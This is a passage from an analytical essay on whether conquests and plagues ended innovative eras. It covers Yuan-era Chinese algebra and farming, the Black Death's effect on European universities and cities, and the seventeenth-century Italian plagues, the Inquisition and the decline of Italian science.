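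Zhu Shijie's algebra is more clearly new. Northern mathematicians had learned to write an equation in one unknown as a column of numbers on a counting board. In his *Jade Mirror of the Four Unknowns* (1303), Zhu put the constant in the middle of the board and the powers of four unknowns above, below, left and right of it. He then combined equations to remove one unknown at a time until he had one equation in one unknown, which he solved digit by digit. Some of his equations reach the fourteenth power. He came from near modern Beijing and travelled for more than twenty years as a teacher, ending up in Yangzhou, which had been Southern Song territory.

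Like the Maragha observatory, Guo's project depended on a conqueror's money, but it is better evidence of recovery because Guo and Zhu both grew up under Mongol rule. Still, nobody in China is known to have taken Zhu's methods further for centuries, and in 1550 a leading Ming mathematician admitted that he couldn't understand the older notation for even one unknown. Zhu's introductory textbook disappeared from China until scholars reprinted it in 1839 from a Korean edition.

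### Was there a turning point?

The historian Mark Elvin argued in 1973 that the Song economy grew by inventing new techniques, whereas in the later empire "invention was almost entirely absent". Most historians who accept such a break place it between the early thirteenth century and the late fourteenth, which makes the Mongols an obvious possible cause. Others think invention slowed but did not stop. Shiba Yoshinobu, who studied Jiangnan in detail, concluded that its economy declined from about 1200 until the Yuan fell.

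Li Bozhong thinks the turning point is an illusion created by exaggerating both Song progress and later stagnation. His evidence is from farming in Jiangnan. Under the Song, farmers there had diked off huge areas of marsh, but the fields stayed wet and often flooded. Yuan officials neglected the waterways for about thirty years, then set up a special office and dredged the rivers that drained the region. Farmers divided the big diked fields into smaller ones that they could pump dry. The first Chinese record of a wind-driven drainage pump dates from this time, and a farming treatise of 1313 describes an iron-pronged hoe that could break up heavy wet soil. More farmers could now follow rice with a winter crop of wheat or beans, although this was still uncommon on the plains.

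Li's chapter claims that rice yields rose by about 60% between the Song and the early Ming. The claim depends on a change in measures. He puts the yield at roughly one *shi* per *mu* (a fifteenth of a hectare) in both periods, but the *shi* grew from 66 litres to 103. Most earlier historians had put the Song yield at two *shi* or more. If they were right, Song farmers harvested at least 132 litres per *mu*, and yields fell. Li answers that the high figures come from exceptional harvests and from officials promoting Jiangnan's methods elsewhere, while rent records from Changshu, one of Jiangnan's richest counties, imply between 0.65 and 1.36 *shi*. His answer is good, though it relies heavily on a few sets of rent records.

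The national figures show no improvement. Broadberry and colleagues give late Northern Song yields of 230 *jin* per *mu* for rice and 210 for wheat (a *jin* is half a kilogram), and an average of 220 for the two crops in 1402. Both results could be true if Jiangnan advanced while other regions declined, which would fit what is known about where the Mongols did most of their killing.

Li's work is strong evidence against the idea that conquest stopped progress in southern farming, but it has little to do with machinery or science. Iron output fell after the Song, but the best-known estimate of its peak may be ten times too high, and Broadberry and colleagues attribute the low Ming figures mainly to the state making fewer weapons and coins. Broadberry and Zhai use a list of 850 notable Chinese scientists who lived between 980 and 1840, but they chart it only from 1270, which is too late to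 compare the Song with what followed.

### Did the Song bring it on themselves?

St. Onge argues in *How paper money led to the Mongol conquest* that economic policy ruined the Song twice before any invader did. In his account, a government that can print money no longer needs a healthy economy to pay its bills, so it can keep harmful policies that would otherwise have bankrupted it. He says the results were inflation, corruption, reckless wars and hostility from landlords and merchants. He dates the first decline to the years after 1069, when the chief minister Wang Anshi introduced price controls and state lending, and the second to the years after 1162, when the emperor Xiaozong took the throne. He presents this history as a warning about modern currencies.

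The argument that conquest ended an innovative era is weak for 1127. Deng and Zheng note that paper notes were legal only in certain regions under the Northern Song. Income per head had also been falling since the 1020s, long before Wang Anshi took office.

The case for blaming internal problems is stronger for the Southern Song. The stock of government notes grew from about 10 million strings of cash in the late 1160s to about 650 million in the 1240s, and the notes lost most of their value. In 1263, to feed the army, the government forced big landowners in Jiangnan to sell it land, largely in exchange for paper money. This alienated people whose support it badly needed. But most of the new notes were issued after war with the Jin resumed in 1206, and many of them after the Mongol war began in 1235, so war contributed to the inflation at least as much as inflation contributed to the defeat.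 The Mongols also conquered Central Asia, the Russian principalities and the caliphate, none of which had paper money, and the Southern Song held out longer than any of them.

Deng offers another internal explanation, the weakness of the Song army. The first Song emperor had seized power in a coup, so he separated generals from their troops to prevent another. The army filled with beggars and bandits, and by one count the Song won only one of 81 clashes with the Khitans, their northern neighbours before the Jurchens. This helps explain why Kaifeng fell, but not why it fell when it did, since the same army had protected 160 years of growth and invention, however poorly.

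Song diplomacy helped bring about both invasions and affected their timing. In 1120 the court agreed to help the Jurchens destroy the Khitan state, and in 1233 it joined the Mongols against the Jurchens' Jin state. Both times it helped remove a state that separated it from a more dangerous one. The invasions still count as outside shocks because the armies came from beyond the empire.

### What each conquest ended

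The conquest of 1127 ended Kaifeng's time as the centre of Chinese learning and government. The era was probably still productive when the conquest came, so the first premise of the argument from history roughly holds. The second premise fails because innovation moved south and later revived in the north too, although individual skills such as Su Song's clockmaking did disappear.

The conquest of 1279 is harder to judge. It ended the dynasty, but southern farming kept improving, and astronomy and algebra did well for at least another generation. Zhu's algebra was lost only later. Possible causes include the civil war of the 1350s and 1360s, the Ming restrictions on trade that Norberg emphasises, and a system of official examinations that gave clever men little reason to study mathematics. The Mongol conquest could also have contributed through slower effects, but the second premise has little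 direct support in this case.

The strongest case for lasting damage from conquest is the Mongol war in northern China from 1211 to 1234, between the conquests of 1127 and 1279. No data series on incomes or inventions covers the region through those years. Even so, the astronomer Guo Shoujing and the mathematician Zhu Shijie both came from there.

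## The Black Death and European learning

Conquest both kills people and destroys property, so it is hard to tell which loss did more harm. The Black Death, the plague that crossed Europe and the Middle East between 1347 and 1352, makes it easier to isolate the effect of losing people. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, call it a comparatively "pure" demographic shock because it left buildings, equipment, roads and livestock untouched. Books survived too. If losing people were enough to end an innovative era, the Black Death should have ended one.

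### How many people died

The plague bacterium, *Yersinia pestis*, reached humans mainly through the fleas of black rats and killed about 70% of those it infected. Estimates of the total death toll differ widely. *Pandemics and Cities* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) found an average mortality of 38.9% across 274 places in western Europe. Sources gave a percentage for only 177 of them. For another 49, the economists converted descriptions into numbers, counting "decimated" as 80% and "spared" as 5%. In *How Many People Died in the Black Death?* (2023), which draws on about 300 local studies, the historian Ole Benedictow considers 60% a cautious estimate. Bailey writes in *Society, economy and the law in fourteenth-century England* that most historians now accept about 50% for England.

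Most of these figures come from places that kept good records. *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity* (Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues, 2022) instead uses pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands. The researchers reasoned that if half the farmers in a region died, cereal pollen should fall and trees should spread over the fields. They compared the century before the plague with the century after it in 21 regions. According to the University of Reading's *Black Death mortality less widespread than thought* (2022), farming declined sharply in Scandinavia, France, south-western Germany, Greece and central Italy, but held steady or grew in Ireland, Iberia and much of central and eastern Europe.

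Pollen measures farming rather than deaths, and survivors who wanted more land could have taken over their dead neighbours' fields. That may be why Iberia looks unharmed in the pollen while written sources report heavy mortality in Spain. The study is still good evidence against applying one death rate to the whole continent. A death rate of about 40% seems reasonable for western Europe, with very large differences between regions.

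Mortality also varied between cities, apparently largely by chance. Venice lost about 60% of its people and Milan about 15%. Jedwab and colleagues found no relationship between a city's death rate and its size, density or access to trade. Death rates did vary with timing. Cities that caught the plague two years after it entered western Europe at Messina in Sicily had death rates 22 percentage points lower on average than those that caught it within a month. Because the plague did not selectively strike places that were already declining, comparisons between cities are unusually fair.

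### Oxford and the supply of teachers

The plague reached Oxford in November 1348 and stayed until the following June, according to University College Oxford. The best-known English scholar it killed was Thomas Bradwardine, who had worked out a mathematical rule relating a body's speed to the force moving it and the resistance it meets. He died in August 1349, a few weeks after becoming Archbishop of Canterbury. MacTutor, a history of mathematics website, says he had probably finished his mathematical work by about 1335, so his death may have had little effect on mathematics.

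In 1931 the historian Anna Campbell argued that universities declined after the plague and that people feared learning would die out. Courtenay (1980), in *The Effect of the Black Death on English Higher Education*, disputed this using biographical registers of Oxford and Cambridge scholars. Yurochko (2009), in *Cultural and Intellectual Responses to the Black Death*, reports his Oxford figures:

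| Period | Recorded Oxford scholars | Compared with 1320–1339 |
|---|---|---|
| 1300–1319 | 1,112 | 7% fewer |
| 1320–1339 | 1,192 | – |
| 1340–1359 | 1,086 | 9% fewer |
| 1360–1379 | 1,100 | 8% fewer |
| 1380–1399 | 1,547 | 30% more |

A fall of 9% is much smaller than the loss of half the population. Yurochko objects that the figures include new students who replaced the dead, so they don't show how many scholars survived. The period 1340–1359 also includes nearly nine years before the plague arrived. If scholars appeared in those years at the same rate as in the 1320s and 1330s, the rate for 1349–1359 was about 16% lower, which is a setback but still far less than the fall in population.

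Both historians could be right, because they were measuring different things. Many scholars probably died, but Oxford took only a small part of each generation and could still fill its places from a much smaller population. Some of the increase after 1380 may come from better record-keeping, since the register includes only scholars whose names are known.

The people who prepared boys for university were harder to replace. Courtenay blamed a decline in the quality of English higher education on the deaths of grammar-school teachers, who taught the Latin that every university course required. Most were clergy, who died at a somewhat higher rate than other people. A shortage of teachers in one generation leaves fewer people able to teach the next. As late as 1439, God's House, now Christ's College, was founded at Cambridge to train grammar masters because so many schools had closed. Courtenay's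 explanation is plausible but still lacks good quantitative support.

### Which universities closed

According to the historian Heinrich Denifle, cited in University Affairs' *The tale of two pandemics*, five of Europe's 30 universities had disappeared by the end of the 1350s, and 15 new ones opened before 1400. Yurochko counts about 25 universities on the eve of the plague. The counts differ partly because some universities existed mainly on paper.

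The oldest universities, including Bologna, Paris, Oxford and Montpellier, all survived. The ones that failed had been founded recently. Yurochko lists five of the nine universities founded between 1300 and 1347 as having closed or had to start again, but some of these failed too late for the plague to be a likely cause. Grenoble failed around the middle of the century and Pisa around 1360, but Rome lasted until the end of the century and Verona into the next. New universities often failed anyway, for lack of money or students.

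The new universities are equally weak evidence that the plague stimulated learning. Some founders did have the plague in mind. In his 1357 charter for Siena, the Holy Roman Emperor Charles IV wrote that pestilence had suffocated "precious knowledge" and that he meant to revive it. But he had founded the University of Prague in 1348 in Bohemia, where there is no direct evidence that the Black Death struck. Kings and dukes also wanted universities for prestige and to train officials. After 1378, when rival popes divided the Church, many German students left French universities, and German towns and princes founded their own.

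Whatever led to their founding, the new universities made European learning less dependent on a few centres. Cracow and Vienna gained universities in the 1360s. The textbook chapter *The Black Death, 1346–1353* notes that students from east of the Rhine then tended to study nearer home instead of travelling to Paris or Bologna.

### Measuring academic human capital

A count of universities gives a tiny college the same weight as the University of Paris. In *Academic Human Capital in European Countries and Regions, 1200-1793*, Curtis, de la Croix and colleagues (2025) built an annual measure that accounts for both the number of scholars and their lasting prominence, using a database of 83,000 people who taught at universities or belonged to academies.

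Each scholar gets a score from nine indicators. Two come from Wikipedia: the length of the scholar's longest page and the number of languages that have one. The other seven come from VIAF, an online service that links the catalogue records of many libraries. They count titles, publishers, countries of publication, co-authors, editions with a modern book number, and publications before and after 1900. The score is

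*q* = −1.38 + Σ *w*ᵢ asinh(*x*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is an indicator, *w*ᵢ is its weight and asinh(*x*) = ln(*x* + √(*x*² + 1)). The weights lie between 0.27 and 0.36. They come from principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum capturing as much as possible of the variation in all nine indicators, in this case 77%.

The asinh function keeps a few very famous scholars from dominating the measure. Voltaire has 396 titles in VIAF, and his less famous contemporary Charles Batteux has 54. The function converts these counts to about 6.7 and 4.7, which reduces the ratio between them from about 7 to about 1.4. Martin Luther has the highest score, 18.3, and Newton has 15.8. The median university scholar after 1500 appears in neither source and scores zero.

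Curtis and colleagues add up the scores of everyone active at a region's universities in a given year, then divide by the number of universities there. After 1348 this average fell most in England and France, where universities followed the Parisian model and concentrated on theology and philosophy. It rose strikingly in northern and central Italy, where they followed Bologna's model and taught mainly law and medicine. Bologna had about 17 professors in 1351 and between 85 and 110 by the 1440s, although the first figure may be low because the plague had just passed.

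The economists suggest that the plague raised demand for doctors and for lawyers to regulate city life and public health, and they note that several Italian universities moved temporarily to escape it. Both explanations are plausible, but the regions also differed in other ways. France was fighting the Hundred Years War, which began in 1337 and damaged the country enormously. The comparison also assumes that the plague hit every region's population equally, which it did not.

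The measure could mislead in other ways. Founding a small university lowers a region's average even if nobody has died or stopped working, and closing a weak one raises it. Modern fame is also a poor guide to medieval ability. Luther's score reflects the Reformation more than his scholarship, while a brilliant teacher whose lectures are lost scores zero. A scholar who had finished his main work by 1335, as Bradwardine probably had, would still add his full score to the total for as long as he held a post.

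England's result is easier to interpret because the country had only two universities, Oxford and Cambridge, throughout. If Oxford's numbers held up as well as Courtenay found, much of the English fall must reflect less prominent scholars rather than fewer of them. Worse schooling could explain that, but so could a decline that began before the plague, since two of Oxford's most famous philosophers, John Duns Scotus and William of Ockham, had left by 1324.

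A regional average can hide exceptional work at a single university. Paris was in one of the regions where the index fell, but its university still produced some of the most original mathematical work of the century. In the decade after the plague, Nicole Oresme, who had studied there in the 1340s, developed a way to draw changing speeds as graphs.

### How cities recovered

For *Pandemics and Cities*, Jedwab and colleagues assembled death rates and population estimates for 165 cities, which held 60% of western Europe's urban population in 1300. They estimated

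population growth since 1300 = α + β × mortality

with growth and mortality both in per cent. For growth up to 1400, β was −0.87, so each extra 10 points of mortality went with a population 8.7 points lower. Replacing nobody would have given −1, so badly hit cities had made up very little ground on the others after fifty years. By 1500 the effect had shrunk to 2.8 points, and by 1600 it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The result held when the economists allowed for geography, trade routes and political institutions, and the badly hit cities had not been growing more slowly before 1300.

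Towns regained their populations mainly through migration. In most towns, deaths exceeded births until the nineteenth century, so they could not recover without newcomers. But a city that had lost half its workers still had its harbour, roads and surrounding farmland, and labour there was worth more. People came from places where the plague had been less severe. York admitted 365% more freemen, residents with the right to trade, in the plague year. Orvieto offered immigrants citizenship and ten years free of taxes and military service. In England, the counties with lower mortality ended up with more deserted villages because their people had left for better wages elsewhere.

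Cities on coasts, rivers or old Roman roads recovered best, and some in poorer locations never recovered. Cities recovered partly by drawing people from other places. Europe as a whole did not regain its pre-plague population until about 1600.

Some cities seem to have recovered much faster than average. In their survey, Jedwab and colleagues give recovery times of 25 years for Venice and 30 for Florence, both of which had lost about 60% of their people. The figure for Florence is hard to believe. Jedwab and colleagues write elsewhere in the survey that the city took many centuries to recover, and a tax census of 1427 recorded only about 37,000 people there, compared with usual estimates of around 100,000 before the plague.

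In 1427 Filippo Brunelleschi was building the dome of Florence's cathedral. The city became the centre of the early Renaissance with well under half the population it had before the Black Death. The plague therefore clearly did not stop Italian innovation, and population recovery is a poor measure of the recovery of learning. Italy's severe plagues of the seventeenth century need to be examined separately.

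### Did scarce labour encourage invention?

Some historians go further and argue that the plague encouraged invention, because employers have more reason to look for ways to use fewer workers when workers are scarce and expensive. The wage evidence fits this argument in some places. In Florence, unskilled workers' real wages, meaning what their pay could buy, rose by 87% between 1348 and 1350. But in England, prices rose so much that real wages did not regain their pre-plague level until the 1380s, according to Jedwab and colleagues. English employers still had trouble finding workers, but they had less incentive to replace them than one would expect from the death toll.

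Employers also had easier options than inventing something. Many English landowners turned ploughland over to sheep, which needed fewer workers and no new technique. Johannes Gutenberg's press, a favourite example of a labour-saving invention, came about a century after the plague. The rise in book production per head after the Black Death may have helped printing by creating a larger market for books, which is a different mechanism from a shortage of scribes.

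Later epidemics allow a more direct test. Franck (2024), in *Labor scarcity, technology adoption and innovation*, studied the cholera epidemics that struck France in 1832, 1849 and 1854. Deaths varied from place to place, partly with summer temperatures. Because nobody yet understood how cholera spread, Franck could use that variation to separate the effect of the deaths from other local differences. In the short run, places that lost a larger share of their people adopted more new farming technology and produced more agricultural innovations, but they adopted less new technology in industry.

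So scarce labour can encourage invention, but not everywhere. Franck attributes the results to a rise in education and skills that followed the labour shortage. The 1832 cholera epidemic was also a much smaller shock than the Black Death. It killed roughly 0.3% of the French population, and farmers could buy or copy existing machines. A plague that kills 40% of the population also removes customers, suppliers and people who know how to build things.

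*Fighting for Growth*, a study of England during the Industrial Revolution, found a similar pattern without an epidemic. Employers adopted more labour-saving machines where the navy recruited heavily, especially where skilled workers were abundant. The Black Death, however, killed skilled workers along with everyone else. These studies make it plausible that labour shortages encouraged some new techniques after 1348, most likely in farming, but they give little reason to credit the plague with the Renaissance.

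### Why Egypt did worse

The plague also reached Egypt, but real wages in Cairo fell during the following century. The historian Stuart Borsch, cited by Jedwab and colleagues, attributes the difference to how each region watered its crops. Most western European farming relied on rain. When workers died, the survivors could abandon the worst land and concentrate on the best, so each produced more.

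Egyptian farming relied on dykes and canals that controlled the Nile flood, and these needed about as much upkeep after the plague as before. Suppose a district of 100 workers needs 20 of them to maintain its canals. If 40 die, maintenance takes a third of the survivors. If they neglect it, floodwater goes to the wrong places and harvests fall even on good land. In Egypt, some ruined farmers turned to banditry, which made repairs harder. Plague kept returning, so the workforce had little chance to recover. The Mamluk officers who drew income from the land generally lived in Cairo and could not leave their estates to their heirs, so they had little reason to pay for long-term repairs.

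The plague did not damage Egypt's canals or Europe's buildings, but the canals decayed because too few people were left to maintain them. English grammar schools had a milder version of this problem, since they also needed a steady supply of people. A university that lost half its students could teach the rest, but a canal system that lost half its workers could not easily be scaled down to match.

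There is less evidence about learning in Egypt and Syria. Chaney's figures imply that the number of scientists in the Islamic world fell in the fourteenth century, and the plague may have contributed. The plague doesn't readily explain why scientists' share of all authors also fell, because it presumably killed religious scholars at a similar rate. Some scientists kept working. Ibn al-Shatir, the Damascus astronomer who developed al-Tusi's methods, lived through the epidemic and built a large sundial for the city's main mosque in 1371. Decaying farmland could have harmed learning more slowly, since many colleges depended on rent from donated land.

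## The Italian plagues of 1629–1631 and 1656–1657

Italy had two great plagues in the seventeenth century, the first mainly in the north and the second mainly in the south. Each killed about a third of the people in its area, probably a smaller share than the Black Death did. Yet Florence led the early Renaissance after the Black Death, whereas by 1700 Italy had fallen behind England and the Netherlands in trade, manufacturing and, by most accounts, science. The economic historian Guido Alfani thinks the later plagues did more lasting damage because they hit Italy much harder than its competitors.

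French and Spanish troops brought the first of these epidemics to Italy in October 1629, when they crossed the Alps to fight over the succession to the duchy of Mantua. By the summer of 1630 it had spread across most of the north, and it then reached Tuscany. The second epidemic reached Sardinia from Spain in 1652 and Naples in April 1656. From Naples it spread through much of the southern mainland and to Rome and Genoa. Alfani knows of no Italian community that suffered both epidemics.

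### Why the countryside mattered

Alfani (2011), in *Plague in Seventeenth Century Europe and the Decline of Italy*, estimated how much of each region's population died of plague during the century:

| Region | Share of population lost to plague (%) |
|---|---|
| Kingdom of Naples | 30–43 |
| Northern Italy | 30–35 |
| South-western Germany and nearby areas | 20–25 |
| Dutch Republic | 15–25 |
| Spain | 18–19 |
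| France | 11–14 |
| England and Wales | 8–10 |

Each Italian figure comes from a single epidemic, while the others add together several. The Spanish figure includes an epidemic in 1599.

Some northern European towns suffered nearly as badly as Italian ones. Leiden lost about 26% of its people in 1635, compared with 33% in Venice in 1630. The two regions differed more in their villages. Alfani uses the term "territorial pervasiveness" for a plague's capacity to infect a whole area, countryside as well as cities. One way to measure it is the share of communities that had an epidemic.

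He collected burial records from 87 communities in northern Italy and looked for years when deaths rose by at least half. Of the 83 with complete records, only five escaped plague during the century. Villages were hardly safer than cities, with 7% escaping compared with 5%. In the English county of Devon, 43% of parishes escaped between 1565 and 1666. The English count used a higher threshold, a doubling of burials, so the figures aren't fully comparable, but applying that threshold to Italy would probably not close the gap. In the worst-hit Italian communities, burials rose to at least ten times the normal number.

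The plague's spread to the countryside mattered because cities still relied on migrants to replace their dead. Amsterdam had six outbreaks between 1602 and 1664, yet it grew from 54,000 people to about 200,000 over the century because the Dutch countryside had people to spare. Italian cities had recovered in the same way after the plague of 1575–77, which mostly spared the villages. After 1630 the villages had no people to spare. Venice lost 46,500 of its 141,000 people and took 70 to 80 years to replace them. Naples lost about half of its 300,000 people in 1656 and did not regain its earlier population until around 1740.

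The Black Death had struck villages too, so the later plagues' spread into the countryside can't alone explain why they might have done more harm. But Italy's losses were now larger relative to its rivals'. England lost roughly half its people in the Black Death, but no more than a tenth to plague in the whole seventeenth century.

### How a temporary loss could become permanent

Fewer workers should mean higher wages for the survivors, and the historian Paolo Malanima argues that the seventeenth-century plagues did raise Italian living standards in the medium to long term. That argument depends on each worker remaining as productive as before. If productivity also fell, employers would want fewer workers at any given wage, and wages could rise or fall.

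Alfani and his co-author Marco Percoco think productivity did fall, and that the damage outlasted the shortage of people. In their account, the plague killed skilled workers in all the main manufacturing cities of the north at once. In the 1570s Venice had recruited replacements from cities the plague had spared, sometimes against the wishes of its own guilds, but in 1630 its neighbours were short of skilled workers too. Italian production fell while northern European manufacturers, who were already competing with Italy, kept working. Their sales grew, which made it easier for them to compete. Meanwhile, Italian investors moved money from workshops into land, which looked safer. By the time Italy had enough workers again, its old customers were buying elsewhere, and winning them back would have required better or cheaper goods than its rivals now made.

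Alfani and Percoco (2014), in an early version of *Plague and long-term development*, turned this into a statistical test. They assumed that a city can have more than one stable size relative to other cities. After a small shock it returns to its old size, but a large enough one moves it to a new, lower one. They estimated

growth in 1650–1700 = α + β × growth in 1600–1650

where growth means the change in a city's share of Italy's population. They used plague mortality to isolate the part of the earlier change that the epidemic had caused. If β is −1, the city later made up the whole loss. If β is 0, it made up none of it.

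Across 35 cities, β was −0.57 after controlling for region and capital status, so by 1700 the hard-hit cities had made up a little over half of their relative loss. With the later period extended to 1750 or 1800, β was close to zero, which suggests that the recovery didn't last, although the margins of error are wide.

They concluded at the time that only cities also hit in 1575–77 declined permanently, and suggested that the first plague had left them "frail". This is the weakest part of the paper. It relies on 12 cities, and it treats a statistically insignificant β in the other 23 as evidence of recovery, when a β of zero would mean no recovery. The estimate for those 23 cities in 1650–1700 was −0.19, with a standard error of about 0.64, which is consistent with both recovery and no recovery.

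The later version is stronger. Alfani (2019), in *Plague and long-term development*, reports that he and Percoco enlarged the sample to 56 cities and found that the plague of 1629–30 lowered the growth path of the cities it struck, with effects lasting until 1800. The share of northern Italians living in towns of more than 5,000 people fell from about 20.4% in 1600 to 16.1% in 1700.

This is good evidence that the plague did lasting harm to particular cities, but weaker evidence that it caused Italy's decline relative to northern Europe, because the model compares Italian cities with one another, not with Amsterdam or London. City size is also an imperfect measure of the economy. The historian Domenico Sella showed that some manufacturing moved to the countryside, where wages were lower and guild rules did not apply, although much of that work was in cheaper or half-finished goods such as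 raw silk.

It would count against the idea that rivals took Italy's markets during the gap if the affected industries were already shrinking, or if places with less plague declined similarly. Output of Venetian woollen cloth had already peaked in 1602, although Alfani considers the northern Italian economy as a whole still strong in 1629. Spain lost a much smaller share of its people than Italy did, but the share of its population living in cities of more than 10,000 fell by 21% during the century, compared with 10% in northern and central Italy and 18% in the south. In Germany, the urban share rose even though plague and the Thirty Years' War both killed huge numbers there.

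Plague therefore explains most of Italy's lost population and probably a large part of its urban decline. It seems unlikely to explain all of the economic decline, since Spain's economy also did badly despite less plague, and at least one major Italian industry had started to shrink before 1629.

### When Italian science fell behind

Science may not have followed the economy, and the best data suggest that it began to fall behind earlier. Curtis and colleagues compared academic human capital per university across Europe and found that it began to rise remarkably in England, the Netherlands and Protestant Germany from about 1500. In central Italy, which includes the universities of Bologna and Rome, it rose with the Renaissance and then stagnated again. They report no separate break around 1630.

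This is weak evidence that the plague had no effect. Tuscany and Rome had relatively light epidemics, and the north-south comparison leaves out northern Italy, where the first plague was worst. Central Italy also founded many universities, which may have pulled its average down. The comparison also excludes academies, the learned societies that first spread in Italy and where much Italian research took place.

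Histories of individual universities also suggest that the decline began early. *Winners and Losers from the Protestant Reformation* (De la Croix and Morault, 2022) collects several of them. One describes a sharp decline at Pavia, in Lombardy, from the late sixteenth century to the mid-eighteenth. According to another, Italy fell at least 20 to 30 years behind other European countries during the seventeenth century, because its universities paid too little to attract famous teachers and because religious and political divisions kept foreign students away.

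Important work nevertheless continued after the plague. Galileo published his defence of the idea that the Earth moves in 1632, and his book on motion and the strength of materials in 1638. His follower Evangelista Torricelli made the first mercury barometer in Florence in the 1640s. Marcello Malpighi, a professor at Bologna, described the capillaries that connect arteries to veins in 1661. Italian science around 1630 was still producing first-rate results but losing its lead, which leaves the question of what had started its relative decline.

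### The Roman Inquisition

In July 1542 Pope Paul III set up the Roman Inquisition, a network of church courts, to suppress Protestant ideas in Italy. Its inquisitors soon also pursued natural philosophers, and in 1559 the Church issued a formal list of forbidden books. Historians have long disagreed about how much this harmed science. Tarrant, in *Censoring Science in Sixteenth-Century Italy*, attributes the difficulty of settling the question partly to the Inquisition's archives, which were closed to all but a few scholars until relatively recently.

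In *Science under Inquisition* (2023), Dewitte, Drago and colleagues tried to measure the harm using biographical records of 11,550 notable Europeans born between 1454 and 1618. They left out people born in places under the older Spanish Inquisition. In about 1550–1560, the number of scientists who ended their careers in Italian states under the Roman Inquisition began to fall behind the number elsewhere.

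Simply comparing the two groups of states would overstate the effect, because some scientists moved from one to the other. Niccolò Buccella, a surgeon from Padua who dissected corpses with his students, fled the threat of arrest in 1571 and eventually became a physician to the king of Poland. His move took one scientist from Italy and added one to Poland, so the gap grew by two.

The economists therefore built a model in which talented people first choose a career and later choose where to live. In simplified form, the value of becoming a scientist is

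expected earnings + *t* ln(1 + *s*) − *d* − *c*

The first extra term is for training, where *s* is the share of scientists among the notable people of the previous generation in one's birthplace and *t* is the effect of having them as teachers. The deterrent *d* is the risk of persecution, which applies only to scientists who live under the Inquisition. The deterrent *c* is the stigma of choosing science, which applies to anyone who grew up under the Inquisition. Emigration removes *d* but not *c*, so the choices of people who moved make it possible to estimate the two separately.

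They found that the Inquisition lowered the probability that a scientist would stay in or move to a given state by almost 11 percentage points. Stigma had no significant effect. Training did, and raising the share of scientists in the previous generation from zero to 100% would increase the chance of choosing science by about 13 points. Actual changes in that share were far smaller. A three-point fall would lower the next generation's chance by only about half a point, so most of the damage seems to have come from the threat itself.

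In the model, 13.9% of notable Italians would have become scientists without the Inquisition and 10.6% with it, a fall of about 24%. The rest of Europe lost out slightly too, because Italy trained fewer people who might have emigrated. An earlier version of *Science under Inquisition* (Dewitte, Drago and colleagues, 2022) found a similar fall, from 16% to 12%, but also a small effect from stigma that disappeared in the later version.

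The main doubt is whether something else changed in Italy at about the same time. The result holds when Italy is compared only with other Catholic states, which makes Catholicism in general an unlikely explanation. It also holds when the model accounts for the number of Inquisition courts in each Italian state. But the model doesn't let pay adjust when the Inquisition is removed, and it relies on who appears in biographical dictionaries, so the 24% figure is uncertain. The timing still fits the Inquisition much better than the plague, because the gap had opened at least 70 years before French and Spanish troops crossed the Alps.

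### Lost links between universities

The Reformation could also have harmed Italian science by cutting off its universities from those in Protestant countries. De la Croix and Morault tested this by mapping Europe's universities as a network, with a link between two universities if at least one scholar had taught at both. They drew a separate map for each of seven periods:

| Period | Links joining Catholic and Protestant universities (%) |
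|---|---|
| 1450–1522 | 20.8 |
| 1523–1597 | 21.1 |
| 1598–1684 | 5.1 |
| 1685–1793 | 3.6 |

The figure for 1450–1522 counts universities that later became Protestant. The share held up until 1597, largely because religious refugees moved between universities, and then it collapsed.

Distance might explain some of this, since most Protestant universities were in the north. De la Croix and Morault estimated how much distance and religion each affected the chance that two universities were linked, then used the estimates to simulate a Europe in which religion made no difference. In the simulation, about 38% of links crossed the religious divide. Compared with the simulation, Catholic universities in 1598–1684 had become less central to the network, and Protestant ones slightly more central.

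More central universities also tended to publish more, which is consistent with travelling scholars bringing new ideas and books. But better universities also attract more scholars, so a university's quality may partly explain its centrality.

Even taken at face value, the effect of lost links is small. The average Catholic university's centrality fell by 0.118 on the study's scale, and each point of lost centrality lowered the logarithm of publications by its five leading scholars by 0.818. Together, these figures imply a fall in publications of about 9%. After allowing for centrality, becoming Protestant was associated with about five times as many publications. That difference could reflect Protestant demand for trained clergy, lighter censorship or the tastes of modern libraries, as well as better scholarship.

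The study also averages across all Catholic universities, from Spain to Poland, and Italy may have been less isolated than most. Padua, in Venetian territory, deliberately tolerated students of other faiths. Both Italian epidemics fall within the period 1598–1684, so the dates are too broad to separate the effect of lost links from that of the plague. Lost links probably contributed to the decline, but they seem less important than the Inquisition.

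### How much the plague can explain

The plague cannot have started the decline of Italian science, which was under way by about 1560, but it could have deepened that decline. If scholars in northern Italy died at the same rate as everyone else, the region lost about a third of its scientists within two years. That loss is larger than the one Dewitte and colleagues attribute to the Inquisition, but it would have been easier to reverse, because Italian universities could have refilled their places from a smaller population, as Oxford did after the Black Death. Plague also killed lawyers and theologians, so it doesn't readily explain why a smaller share of talented Italians went into science.

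The more plausible long-term effect is financial. Poorer cities had less to spend on professors, and historians give low pay as one reason for the decline of Italian universities. In 1669 Bologna's leading astronomer, Giovanni Domenico Cassini, left for Paris, where Louis XIV paid him handsomely. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the universities' decline came from the plague. A good test would compare universities in badly hit areas, such as Padua, with those in areas that escaped lightly, such as Pisa.

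Florence is a rough version of that test. It escaped the worst of the plague, losing only about 14% of its people in 1630, but it still did not keep its place at the front of European science. In 1657 the ruling Medici family founded the Accademia del Cimento there, one of Europe's first societies devoted to experiments. The academy closed after ten years, when its patron became a cardinal and several members left.

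Plague is therefore a plausible major cause of northern Italy's urban decline after 1630, but at most a secondary cause of its scientific decline. The Inquisition is a more likely cause of the scientific decline, because the timing fits and there is direct evidence that it drove scientists away.

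## How concentration makes knowledge easier to lose

The third premise of the argument from history is that shocks ended innovative eras because knowledge was concentrated. "Concentrated" could mean that most scholars worked in one place, or that few copies of their work existed. Many of the region's best astronomers worked at the Maragha observatory, but their work outlived the building because copies had spread. When the library of Tripoli was lost, any book that had no copy elsewhere was lost too.

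"Losing" knowledge can also mean either losing what a society already knows or keeping it but no longer adding to it. Zhu Shijie's introductory textbook survived in Korea, but in China work on his kind of algebra stopped for centuries. Extra copies protect existing knowledge well but do much less to sustain new work, which depends on people who have money and equipment and can work together.

### Copies and shared causes

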